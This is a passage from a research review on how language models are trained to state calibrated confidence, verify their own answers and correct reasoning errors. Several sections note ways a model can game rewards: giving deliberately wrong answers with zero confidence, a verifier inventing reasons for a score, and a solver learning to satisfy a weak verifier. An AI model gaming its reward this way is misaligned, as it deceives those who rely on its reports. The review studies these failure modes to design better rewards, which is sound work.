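from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.5, a mistake costs 1 point, so a model with a 60% chance of being right expects 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points and should answer. With t = 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points. The same model now expects 0.6 − 3.6 = −3 points and should decline. Kalai and colleagues proposed this scoring for benchmarks and did not train a model with it.

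### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state its confidence as a number. The model reasons, answers and gives a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c = 1 for a right answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the rewards are:

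| Stated confidence | If right | If wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

In general, the average reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². It is highest when q = p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The Brier score alone would not have this effect, because a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. The choice of penalty matters too. If the squared term were replaced by log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, an answer with an accurate 60% confidence would get an average reward of 0.6 + 0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4 = −0.07. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would get 0, so training would favour the wrong answer.

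The main experiment used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. The researchers removed at least one necessary paragraph from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups.

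| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The comparison with plain RLVR is uneven because that model was not trained to state its confidence. The second model is a fairer baseline. The confidence reward beats it only slightly but requires one model instead of two.

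The reward also helped the model give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. For a random pair of one right and one wrong HotpotQA answer, the right one had the higher confidence 69% of the time, compared with 50% after RLVR, which is no better than guessing. On mathematics, though, the separate model did better, with 78% against 67%.

Asking the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. But the trained model was still overconfident on unfamiliar tasks, where its confidence was off by 21 percentage points on average. It sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

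### How often leading models guess

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests whether models decline factual questions they can't answer. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only partially.

In autumn 2026, the lowest hallucination rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The benchmark's main score therefore adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 67, because it answered the most questions correctly, 79%. Those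 figures imply that it answered about 12% of questions wrongly, a hallucination rate of roughly 57%, far above that of the two Gemini models.

Scores on the benchmark have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it, the best models scored only slightly above zero, and the current version has dropped questions that had become too easy. These figures do not show how much of the improvement, or of the difference between models, comes from rewarding accurate confidence.

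### When judging is easier than answering

A model can learn from its own verdicts only if it judges answers better than it produces them. A result by Kalai and colleagues gives some theoretical reason to expect this. They use a model's probabilities to test whether statements are valid, accepting any statement whose probability is above a threshold. They prove that, under certain conditions, the model's error rate when producing statements is at least about twice its error rate on this test.

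Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied how this gap develops. They fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. They asked the models either to supply each fact or to say whether a proposed answer was correct. All the models learned to judge the facts before they could supply them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the ability to judge the original facts also faded more slowly than the ability to supply them.

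After training on a new cure for the same disease, the models gave the new cure when asked for one, but they accepted both the old and the new when asked about each separately. A model that checked its own work by judging each answer separately could therefore approve an answer it would no longer give.

Davidson and colleagues distinguish this gap in factual recall from a computational gap, such as a sudoku being easier to check than to solve, and from a gap in taste, such as recognising good prose without being able to write it. Evidence about one kind of gap does not automatically apply to another. For example, a model may recognise facts well but fail to notice a mistake in a proof it has just written.

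### Self-trained verification

In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model to find mistakes in attempted solutions. A label of "wrong" doesn't show where a solution fails, and expert comments are expensive. But when a model can compare the attempt with a correct solution, it can often find a flaw it would otherwise miss.

They therefore used one model in two roles. The teacher sees the problem x, an attempted solution y and a reference solution y\*. The pupil sees only the problem and the attempt. Each writes a verdict and feedback, and training adjusts the pupil to minimise

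L = D( pupil's response given x, y ‖ teacher's response given x, y, y\* ) + λ · L_verdict

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities that the two assign to possible responses. L_verdict is a reinforcement-learning term that rewards the pupil for accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. After training, the pupil can verify answers without a reference solution.

At test time, the verifier works with another model, the solver, in a loop:

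1. The solver writes a solution.
2. The verifier accepts it, or rejects it and gives feedback.
3. After a rejection, the solver revises the solution using the feedback, and the verifier checks it again.

The loop ends when the verifier accepts a solution or after 20 rounds.

The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, in both roles. The "hardest" problems were those it had failed in all its initial attempts (32 per problem in mathematics), and the "hard" ones were those it had solved in fewer than 20% of those attempts. The larger models in the table made one attempt at each problem without a verifier.

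| Solver and verifier | Hardest maths | Hard maths | Hardest science | Hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained verifier | roughly 3% | 20.6% | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| 8B, self-trained verifier | 5.5% | 27.4% | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| 32B, no verifier | 2.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 25.1% |
| 235B, no verifier | not tested | not tested | 8.0% | 23.6% |

The method roughly doubled accuracy on the hardest set of mathematics problems and raised it by about a third on the hard set. Wu and Raghunathan say that it roughly doubles accuracy on hard mathematics, which is true only of the hardest set. The gains in science are much larger. The comparison with bigger models leaves out the computation used by the loop, in which the small model may write 20 revisions and as many reviews.

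Other ways of training the verifier helped little in mathematics. Rewarding only correct verdicts helped slightly, but fine-tuning on feedback written by the teacher did not help. The pupil learned to continue the teacher's text but later had to continue its own, and Wu and Raghunathan attribute the failure to this distribution shift. A similar shift made imitation fail in Kumar and colleagues' experiments.

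The method seems to improve both verdicts and feedback. To isolate the effect of the feedback, the researchers replaced the verifier's verdicts with the correct ones. On the hard problems, feedback from the untrained model raised accuracy by 5.2 points compared with just saying that the solution seemed wrong, and feedback from the trained verifier added another 3.2 points.

Better verdicts matter because a solver can learn to satisfy a bad verifier within a single conversation. With the untrained verifier, scores rose with each round of revision while accuracy stayed about the same. When the trained and untrained verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, the trained one accepted about three to five times as many correct solutions.

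The verifier can also be smaller than the solver. A trained verifier with 4 billion parameters raised the 8-billion-parameter solver's accuracy on hard mathematics to 26.4%, almost as much as the larger verifier did.

The method needs reference solutions for its training problems, so it can't learn directly from problems that nobody has solved. The reward for verdicts depends only on the final answer, so the verifier gets the reward for accepting a right answer reached by a shortcut, even if the teacher's comments criticised the reasoning.

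### Training the solver with the verifier in the loop

Wu and Raghunathan next trained the solver inside the loop, keeping the verifier fixed. They started from a solver that they had already trained with RLVR until it stopped improving. The solver writes a solution, receives feedback and revises, and its reward depends on whether the final answer is right.

The solver got better at using feedback, and its first attempts also improved. Without any verifier at test time, accuracy rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest mathematics problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard ones. Continuing ordinary RLVR for the same number of steps brought no gain. The two methods may not have used the same amount of computation, however, since one episode in the loop can contain several solutions and reviews.

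A further experiment tested how much of this improvement depended on the trained verifier:

| Solver's training | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR only | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| In the loop, with its own feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| In the loop, with the trained verifier | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The loop produced most of the first-attempt gain even when the solver reviewed its own work. The trained verifier added 1.4 points on the first attempt and 3.9 points after 20 rounds. The loop may help because revision gives the model more chances to reach a right answer on problems where its first attempts all fail, so training has more successes to reinforce.

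### DeepSeekMath-V2: rewarding honest assessment of proofs

Checking the final answer can't show whether a proof is correct, because the question already states what must be proved. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model asked to write and assess a proof tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The DeepSeek team set out to train models to judge proofs, and then to judge their own.

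Mathematicians first scored sample proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The team trained a verifier to list a proof's problems and predict its score s. For a predicted score s′, the reward was

1 − |s′ − s|

A verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing reasons for it. To prevent that, the team trained a "meta-verifier" on experts' ratings of the verifier's reports. The meta-verifier checks whether the problems in a report exist and justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average quality of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. Those quality ratings also came from the meta-verifier, so they are not independent evidence of improvement.

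The model that writes proofs, the generator, must follow each proof with an assessment and a score of its own. Its reward is

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score, and m is the meta-verifier's rating of the assessment. An answer in the wrong format earns nothing. If m is 1, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
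|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

When a proof fails, the generator earns 0.24 more reward for reporting the failure than for claiming success. But a good proof earns far more, so the generator gains nothing by writing a bad one on purpose and reporting it.

This reward trains a model to judge proofs and find faults, but not to report accurate probabilities. Suppose a generator estimates that its proof has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0. The term 1 − |s′ − s| averages 0.6 if it reports a score of 1, 0.5 if it reports 0.5, and 0.4 if it reports 0, so it does best by reporting a perfect score. Under Damani and colleagues' squared penalty, the best report would be 0.6.

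As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new labelled examples. The team had the verifier review each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check every problem it reported. A proof got a low score only if the meta-verifier confirmed enough reports of a flaw, and a 1 if it confirmed none. The team sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

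The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own verifier. The team used a great deal of computation, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 reviews of each proof. They also did not compare generators trained with and without the reward for self-assessment, so its contribution is unclear.

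### The gap between a model's own labels and the right answers

DeepSeek's system began with expert labels, and self-trained verification relies on reference solutions. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a model can improve without either. The model receives only a set of problems and has to produce all the solutions and verdicts itself.

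The problems were logic puzzles about groups of people, each of whom either always tells the truth or always lies. The model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution several times. A solution counted as right if the share of favourable verdicts passed a threshold, and as wrong if the share of unfavourable verdicts did. DPO then trained the model to prefer the solutions labelled right. In another version, the model revised rejected solutions and learned from the cases in which it accepted the revision. A third version used the correct answers as labels.

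Training puzzles involved two or three people, and test puzzles involved two to eight. The table shows test accuracy for three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model.

| Labels | 1B | 4B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.8% | 31.0% | 47.5% |
| The model's own verdicts | 8.4% | 40.7% | 51.1% |
| Its own verdicts, with revision | 7.8% | 42.2% | 52.8% |
| Correct answers | 12.5% | 46.6% | 53.6% |

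The results for the model's own verdicts use the best of four thresholds, and a developer could not have identified that threshold without correct answers. The other three made the smallest model worse than it was before training.

With revision, the 12-billion-parameter model trained on its own labels came close to the version trained on correct answers. This comparison slightly favours self-training, because the version trained on correct answers did not use revised solutions. For the 4-billion-parameter model, more training widened the gap between the two methods. After training on easy puzzles and then on harder ones, it reached 44.8% with its own labels and 53.3% with correct answers.

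Training the model on its own verdicts raised its accuracy on a single attempt but left the share of puzzles it solved within 32 attempts largely unchanged. Qi and colleagues conclude that the method mainly makes a model more likely to choose solutions it could already find. Yue and colleagues concluded much the same about RLVR. Gains were much smaller when the training problems included proofs and open-ended scientific questions, with accuracy on MATH-500 rising only from 75.8% to 77.4%. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model could not reliably spot plausible but flawed reasoning, though they could not rule out a mismatch between the training and test problems.

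### Checking causal answers by rule

A program can check answers to some causal questions without a reference answer or a model's opinion. For example, given the causal graph, it can determine whether any proposed set of variables is valid to adjust for when estimating an effect from observational data.

*When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) uses such a program, CALVER, to choose among a model's attempts. The usual alternative is to take the most common answer, which can fail when a question has several right answers. Suppose 60% of attempts are valid but split evenly among four sets of variables, and the other 40% all give the same invalid set. Each valid set gets 15% of the vote, so the invalid one wins.

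CALVER scores each attempt on six checks, including whether the chosen variables are valid for the graph, whether any calculation is correct and whether the final answer follows from the result. It picks the highest-scoring attempt. On questions with several valid answers, it chose a right one 42.1% of the time. Voting, a learned reward model, the model's own confidence and another language model acting as judge all scored between 27% and 31%. Removing the checks on causal validity but keeping those on format lowered CALVER's accuracy to 23.5%.

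CALVER has an advantage on this benchmark because the benchmark grades answers by the same rule that CALVER applies. In a harder test, the models had to work out the causal graph from a story that described the causal relations. CALVER checked each attempt against the model's proposed graph, while the grading used the true one. CALVER still beat voting, by 50.9% to 33.3%, although the models recovered the whole graph only about a third of the time. Errors in the graph are harmless if they don't affect the question, but one missing common cause can let an invalid answer pass.

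Vaidya and colleagues also trained a step scorer to imitate CALVER's scores. On questions about the size of a causal effect, it chose answers no better than voting did, and giving it more attempts to choose from did not help. The rule-based program kept improving as the number of attempts grew.

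## Whether the checking that reasoning models write corrects their errors

Reasoning models often check their work without being asked. After reaching an answer, they may write "wait" or "let me verify" and go over the problem again before giving a final answer. Researchers have measured how often this checking corrects an error, but their results depend heavily on which errors and checks they count.

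### Checks after the first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected solutions to competition mathematics problems from five benchmarks. They took 3,427 solutions from each of eight open reasoning models, which had between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters. Another language model marked every line that stated a candidate answer, without judging whether it was right. People checked 426 of these marks and accepted 94%. A program then compared each candidate with the correct answer.

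The researchers count the text between one candidate answer and the next as one reflection. Over 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure understates how useful checking is, because it includes reflections on answers that were already right. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems, gets 80 right at first and writes four reflections on each problem. If it corrects 8 of the 20 wrong answers, only 2% of its 400 reflections are corrective, but it has corrected 40% of its errors.

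Comparing the models' first and final accuracies gives a fairer measure. The last column below shows the gain in accuracy as a share of the wrong first answers, so it subtracts right answers that became wrong from wrong answers that were corrected.

| Model | Benchmark | First answer | Final answer | Net share of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 85.2% | 90.8% | 38% |
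| | AIME 2025 | 33.8% | 35.4% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% |
| | AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | MATH-500 | 95.2% | 98.4% | 67% |
| | AIME 2025 | 85.8% | 86.2% | 3% |

The better models made few errors on MATH-500, the easier benchmark, and corrected most of them, but they corrected very few of their errors on AIME 2024. Some of the MATH-500 corrections may not be real, since the marking model could have mistaken an intermediate value for a wrong first answer. The models also checked more on MATH-500, where they needed to less. Magistral Small stated an average of 9.3 candidate answers per solution there, compared with 3.9 on AIME 2024.

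Checking uses many tokens, but it corrects some errors. Kang and colleagues tested its value by making Qwen3-8B stop reasoning at its first candidate answer. This cut token use by 29.9%, but average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, which means a quarter more errors. On MATH-500, the error rate more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%.

### What models learn from examples of checking

Kang and colleagues also tested whether examples of reflection teach a model to correct itself. They made six versions of a training set by cutting off solutions written by Qwen3-8B at the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on each version. Every version had 28 million tokens, so those with more reflection covered fewer problems.

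Models trained on solutions cut off after the sixth answer scored 4.05 points higher, on average, than those trained on solutions cut off after the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and better reflection for 0.3. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions, reflection accounted for 1.15 points of a 3.8-point gain. The researchers suggest that training on reflection shows a model several ways to solve the same problem, which improves its first attempt.

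This experiment gave the models little chance to learn to correct errors. The solutions were correct wherever the researchers cut them, so the extra reflections mostly confirmed answers that were already right. To address this, a second experiment used about 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had written both a solution that corrected a wrong answer and one that only confirmed a right answer. The researchers varied the share of correcting solutions from 0% to 100%. In both fine-tuned models, the chance that a right candidate followed a wrong one stayed between about 4% and 6%, with no upward trend.

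Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also improved first answers more than reflection. In two open models, it raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 and 4.6 points, but the contribution of reflection by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. The comparison did not include methods such as SCoRe, which train revision directly.

### How corrections fail

A model can announce a correction without making one. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE* (short for "Forest of Errors"), studied this by inserting prompts that signalled an error into Qwen3-8B's reasoning. They sorted its responses into three kinds:

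- In a true correction, the model found the error and fixed it.
- In a fake correction, it edited the text but went on reasoning from the original mistake.
- In a refusal, it denied the error or left it in place.

On the reworded baker problem, a fake correction would be to write "I misread the word 'left'" and then subtract anyway.

While the model was still working on its first solution, 67.1% of its responses were true corrections and 32.4% were fake. In later solutions to the same problem, 64.2% were fake and 31.1% were refusals, leaving fewer than 5% as true corrections. The prompts had already signalled an error, so the model cannot have failed every time because it didn't suspect one. But the errors came from the first fifth of the reasoning, so by the later solutions the model had written much more text based on them. The experiment does not separate the effect of this extra text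 from that of having already reached an answer.

Jiang and colleagues also conclude that later solutions do more harm than good. Of the AIME 2025 cases in which the first and later solutions were not both right, 13% to 19% went from right to wrong and only 4% to 7% from wrong to right. Kang and colleagues found small net gains on the same competition, including for two models that both teams tested. The early-stopping experiment by Kang and colleagues is the more direct evidence. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer lowered its AIME 2025 accuracy from 70.8% to 65.0%.

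Jiang and colleagues' early-stopping method raised the same model's score from 61.1% to 63.3%, a gain of only two right answers in 90 attempts. The gain may not come from stopping early, because the method also steers the first solution away from likely errors.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, classified 277,534 reasoning steps by the kind of thinking they expressed. Most reflective steps were only checks of earlier work, and few changed the approach or analyzed why an attempt had failed. The researchers then looked at the checks that two models wrote after an initial answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers, all with formatting mistakes. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

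In a further test, Chen and colleagues took 62 cases in which either model had failed to repair a wrong answer. They cut the reasoning off after that answer and told the model to look for the cause of the mistake, consider alternatives and change its strategy. The models then solved 43 of the 62 problems (69%), a much higher rate than their own checks achieved. But all 62 answers were wrong, so the instruction gave the models outside feedback that they had made a mistake. The researchers did not compare it with simply asking for another attempt, or report how many right answers the same instruction would make wrong.

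Identifying an answer as wrong does not always help a model avoid repeating the fault. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new trick questions for a psychological test. Each question needed a single right answer and a tempting wrong one, and could not copy an existing question. When a question failed, the model explained the failure, wrote itself advice and tried again.

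The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. Of the failed retries, 85.4% had the same kind of fault as the original. Some repetition would occur by chance if one kind of fault is very common, and the language models that judged the questions agreed only moderately with human judges. Still, the models could often describe a fault and then repeat it.

### Recovering from inserted errors

Results are more favourable in experiments that insert errors into a model's reasoning. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models each write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then introduced a mistake, such as changing 1.5 to 15 or multiplication to division, and the original model continued the solution. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partial solutions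 to complete, some containing a wrong calculation. Both studies used the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

| Study | Model | Accuracy without the error | With the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver and colleagues | Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| | QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% |
| Aravindan and Kejriwal | Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
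| | GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 98% |

Small models usually carried the mistake through to the end, while the strongest models nearly always recovered. The second study used only 100 problems per condition, so a difference of a few points between the top models means little.

The drop in accuracy also depended on the kind of error. Averaged over the 13 models, accuracy fell by 18 points after a wrong calculation, 8.6 after a change of units, 2.8 after a false equation attributed to the problem's author, 2.2 after missing steps and 0.4 after irrelevant additions. The result for units is doubtful because many questions did not specify which units the answer should use.

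von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, disrupted the reasoning of nine open reasoning models at five points along the way. They inserted wrong steps, invented mathematical facts, random characters and paragraphs from Wikipedia, among other things. A model passed if at least five of its eight continuations reached the right answer. Most models passed nearly every time, and the two strongest stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps in a row.

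The models often wrote "wait" just after a disruption, and expressing doubt seems to be part of how they recover. Paraphrasing the reasoning so far removed most expressions of doubt. Although this introduced no errors, it lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. But adding "Wait" after a wrong step raised the pass rate on logic problems by less than one point on average. The models had little room to improve on these problems, so the test doesn't show whether adding "Wait" would help with errors they usually miss.

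### Why the results differ

These findings can all be true, because an inserted error differs from one that a model makes itself. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved. An inserted slip such as "48 − 19 = 31" therefore conflicts with what the model would normally write, whereas subtracting because of the word "left" does not. Silver and colleagues warn that their inserted mistakes may have been artificially easy to correct for this reason, and suggest inserting wrong steps that the model gives a high probability.

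Tests of recovery from an inserted error may mostly measure how well a model can solve the problem again. QwQ-32B passed 97.1% of the time when von Recum and colleagues had it take over disrupted reasoning from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The small model passed only 67.1% of the time when it took over from QwQ, about the same as with its own reasoning.

The studies also look at different parts of the reasoning. Suppose the baker makes four trays of 12 rolls and sells 19. A model might write "4 × 12 = 46", correct this to 48 and then answer 29. Kang and colleagues' method would classify this solution as right the first time, with no correction, because the model fixed the error before giving its first candidate answer. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 12,254 tokens before its first candidate answer, so it could have made many corrections that the method does not count.

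*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) provides some evidence about those earlier repairs. It estimated a small reasoning model's chance of success at different points in its AIME 2025 solutions by having the model continue repeatedly from each point. Among solutions that ended correctly, most self-corrections barely changed the chance of success, some lowered it, and a few raised it a lot. A model can therefore benefit from checking even if most of its checks have little effect.

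Newer models may check more effectively. Chen and colleagues found that self-checking was more common in right solutions than in wrong ones for MiniMax-M2, a model from late 2025, but not for DeepSeek-R1, though this is only a correlation. The newest models in the error-insertion experiments also date from late 2025, and most of the models whose reflections researchers have counted are older. Researchers need the full reasoning text to count reflections, so the counts come from open models and may not describe the strongest models of late 2026.

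### When checking should help

Wolf and colleagues also developed a mathematical theory of when repeated attempts with checking should beat independent attempts. They treat a solution as a path of n steps with up to W options at each step. If a model chooses each step correctly with probability p, an independent attempt succeeds with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.8 and n = 30, that is about 0.12%, or one success in roughly 800 attempts.

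In the theory, the model keeps its failed attempts in view. After each failure, it marks one step as wrong and becomes less likely to take that step again from the same point:

new score = original score − η × (number of times the step has been marked)

A step's score is the logarithm of its relative probability, so each mark multiplies the step's odds by e^(−η). The best value of η depends on how reliable the marks are. In a simplified model where a mark falls on the first wrong step with probability r and otherwise on the last right one, the best η is log(r/(1 − r)). If r = 0.8, each mark at that η cuts the step's odds to a quarter of their previous value.

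Checking helps more when the model catches early mistakes, because rejecting a wrong step also rejects every path that continues from it. If the model finds the earliest mistake often enough, the number of attempts it needs grows roughly in proportion to n × W instead of exponentially with n. If it finds only mistakes in the second half of a solution until it has ruled them all out, and each wrong path keeps branching, its chance of choosing the right first step doesn't improve during the first 2^(n/2) attempts, which is about 33,000 when n = 30. Marking a wrong step as correct lowers the chance of success.

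This could explain why rechecking the arithmetic so often doesn't help. In the baker problem, the mistake is the decision to subtract, so a check that starts from "48 − 19" can't find it. Reasoning models have become better at finding mistakes in solutions they are given. On five tasks where the model must identify the first wrong step, von Recum and colleagues report scores of 17% to 62% for GPT-4 and 64% to 92% for o3.

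The theory also requires the model to give the right step some probability at every point, since rejecting wrong steps cannot help if the model would never try the right one. Wolf and colleagues tested their assumption that models can find early mistakes on a model with 4 billion parameters, which often located the first wrong step in simple calculations. But they had inserted those mistakes themselves, so the test does not show that models can find the source of their own. The theory further assumes that a model never resumes from a step it has rejected. Real models do, and Wolf and colleagues found that the resulting loops accounted for many of the failed solutions.

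## Longer, harder and reworded problems

The more steps a problem takes, the more chances a model has to make an error that it fails to correct. Depth generalisation means solving problems that need more steps than those in training. A test of it might add another twenty sales and deliveries to the baker's problem. Robustness means solving problems whose surface details have changed but whose solution takes the same steps, for example when candles replace the rolls or the problem mentions that the shop opens at seven. A model can pass one test and fail the other, since subtracting whenever the word "left" appears would still work for the candles but would fail on the longer problem.

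A proper test of depth requires knowing how long the training problems were. Researchers know this for small models they train themselves, such as the one that learned transitivity from short causal chains and then handled longer ones. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) fine-tuned a small model on block-stacking puzzles, and the model solved 97% of the validation puzzles and 81% of larger ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, the same model solved none of the larger puzzles, but it had solved only one in nine of the validation puzzles, so it had learned very little that could generalise. Companies rarely disclose what their models trained on, so most tests of commercial models lengthen a problem until the model fails.

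### How small errors add up

As in Wolf and colleagues' theory, if a model gets each step right with independent probability p, its chance of getting k steps right is pᵏ, so accuracy can fall quickly as problems get longer. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, with a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length and squares the chance of success. A model that gets 99.5% of moves right would solve the 7-disk puzzle about half the time, the 8-disk puzzle about a quarter of the time and the 10-disk puzzle less than 1% of the time. A model that has learned the correct method could therefore still show a sudden collapse in accuracy.

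Dziri and colleagues used this kind of reasoning in *Faith and Fate* (2023) to argue that language models face a basic limit on compositional tasks, which chain many simple operations together. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. The later puzzle experiments show that neither assumption holds for current reasoning models.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

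The best-known dispute about depth began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The Apple team tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checkers Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line by sliding and jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 |
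| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Restack n blocks in a given order | Roughly proportional to n |

Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and a program checked every move. The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a model built on the same base. The models without extended reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and the accuracy of both groups fell to about zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks.

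The models' reasoning text grew longer as the puzzles grew, but it began to shrink near the point of collapse, even though most attempts were well below the token limit. Reasoning that shrinks as problems grow can't reliably solve some kinds of problem. *RELIC* (2025) tested whether models could tell if a string of symbols fitted a set of grammar rules. To solve every case of this task, a chain of thought has to get longer as the grammar and the string do. The most advanced reasoning models in that study also fell to near chance on the larger grammars.

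Shojaee and colleagues then put a solution algorithm in the prompt, and accuracy hardly changed. They took this as evidence that the models could not reliably follow prescribed steps. That is reasonable for the Tower of Hanoi, where the prompt gave the standard procedure. But the algorithm for Checkers Jumping was a search that tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends, so a model following it would still have had to find the solution.

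The results also don't fit a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. It solved the 31-move, 5-disk puzzle nearly every time, yet it failed the 11-move River Crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer examples of River Crossing because it is rarer on the web.

### Output limits, impossible puzzles and code

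The critic Gary Marcus treated the paper as a serious blow to language models in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, but conceded that many people also fail with 8 disks. Lawsen (2025) instead blamed the design of the experiments in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by the model Claude Opus.

One of Lawsen's objections, that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution, was plainly right. The unsolvable ones had six or more pairs and a boat that held three people. Shojaee and colleagues removed them in a revised version and pointed out that the models had mostly failed starting at three pairs, which can be solved.

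Lawsen also argued that the models reached their output limits, or stopped because the answer was getting long. One model had written "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". But at about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution fits within 64,000 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledged that most models failed before 9 disks. Stopping early also leaves the list of moves incomplete, whereas Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves well before the end. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

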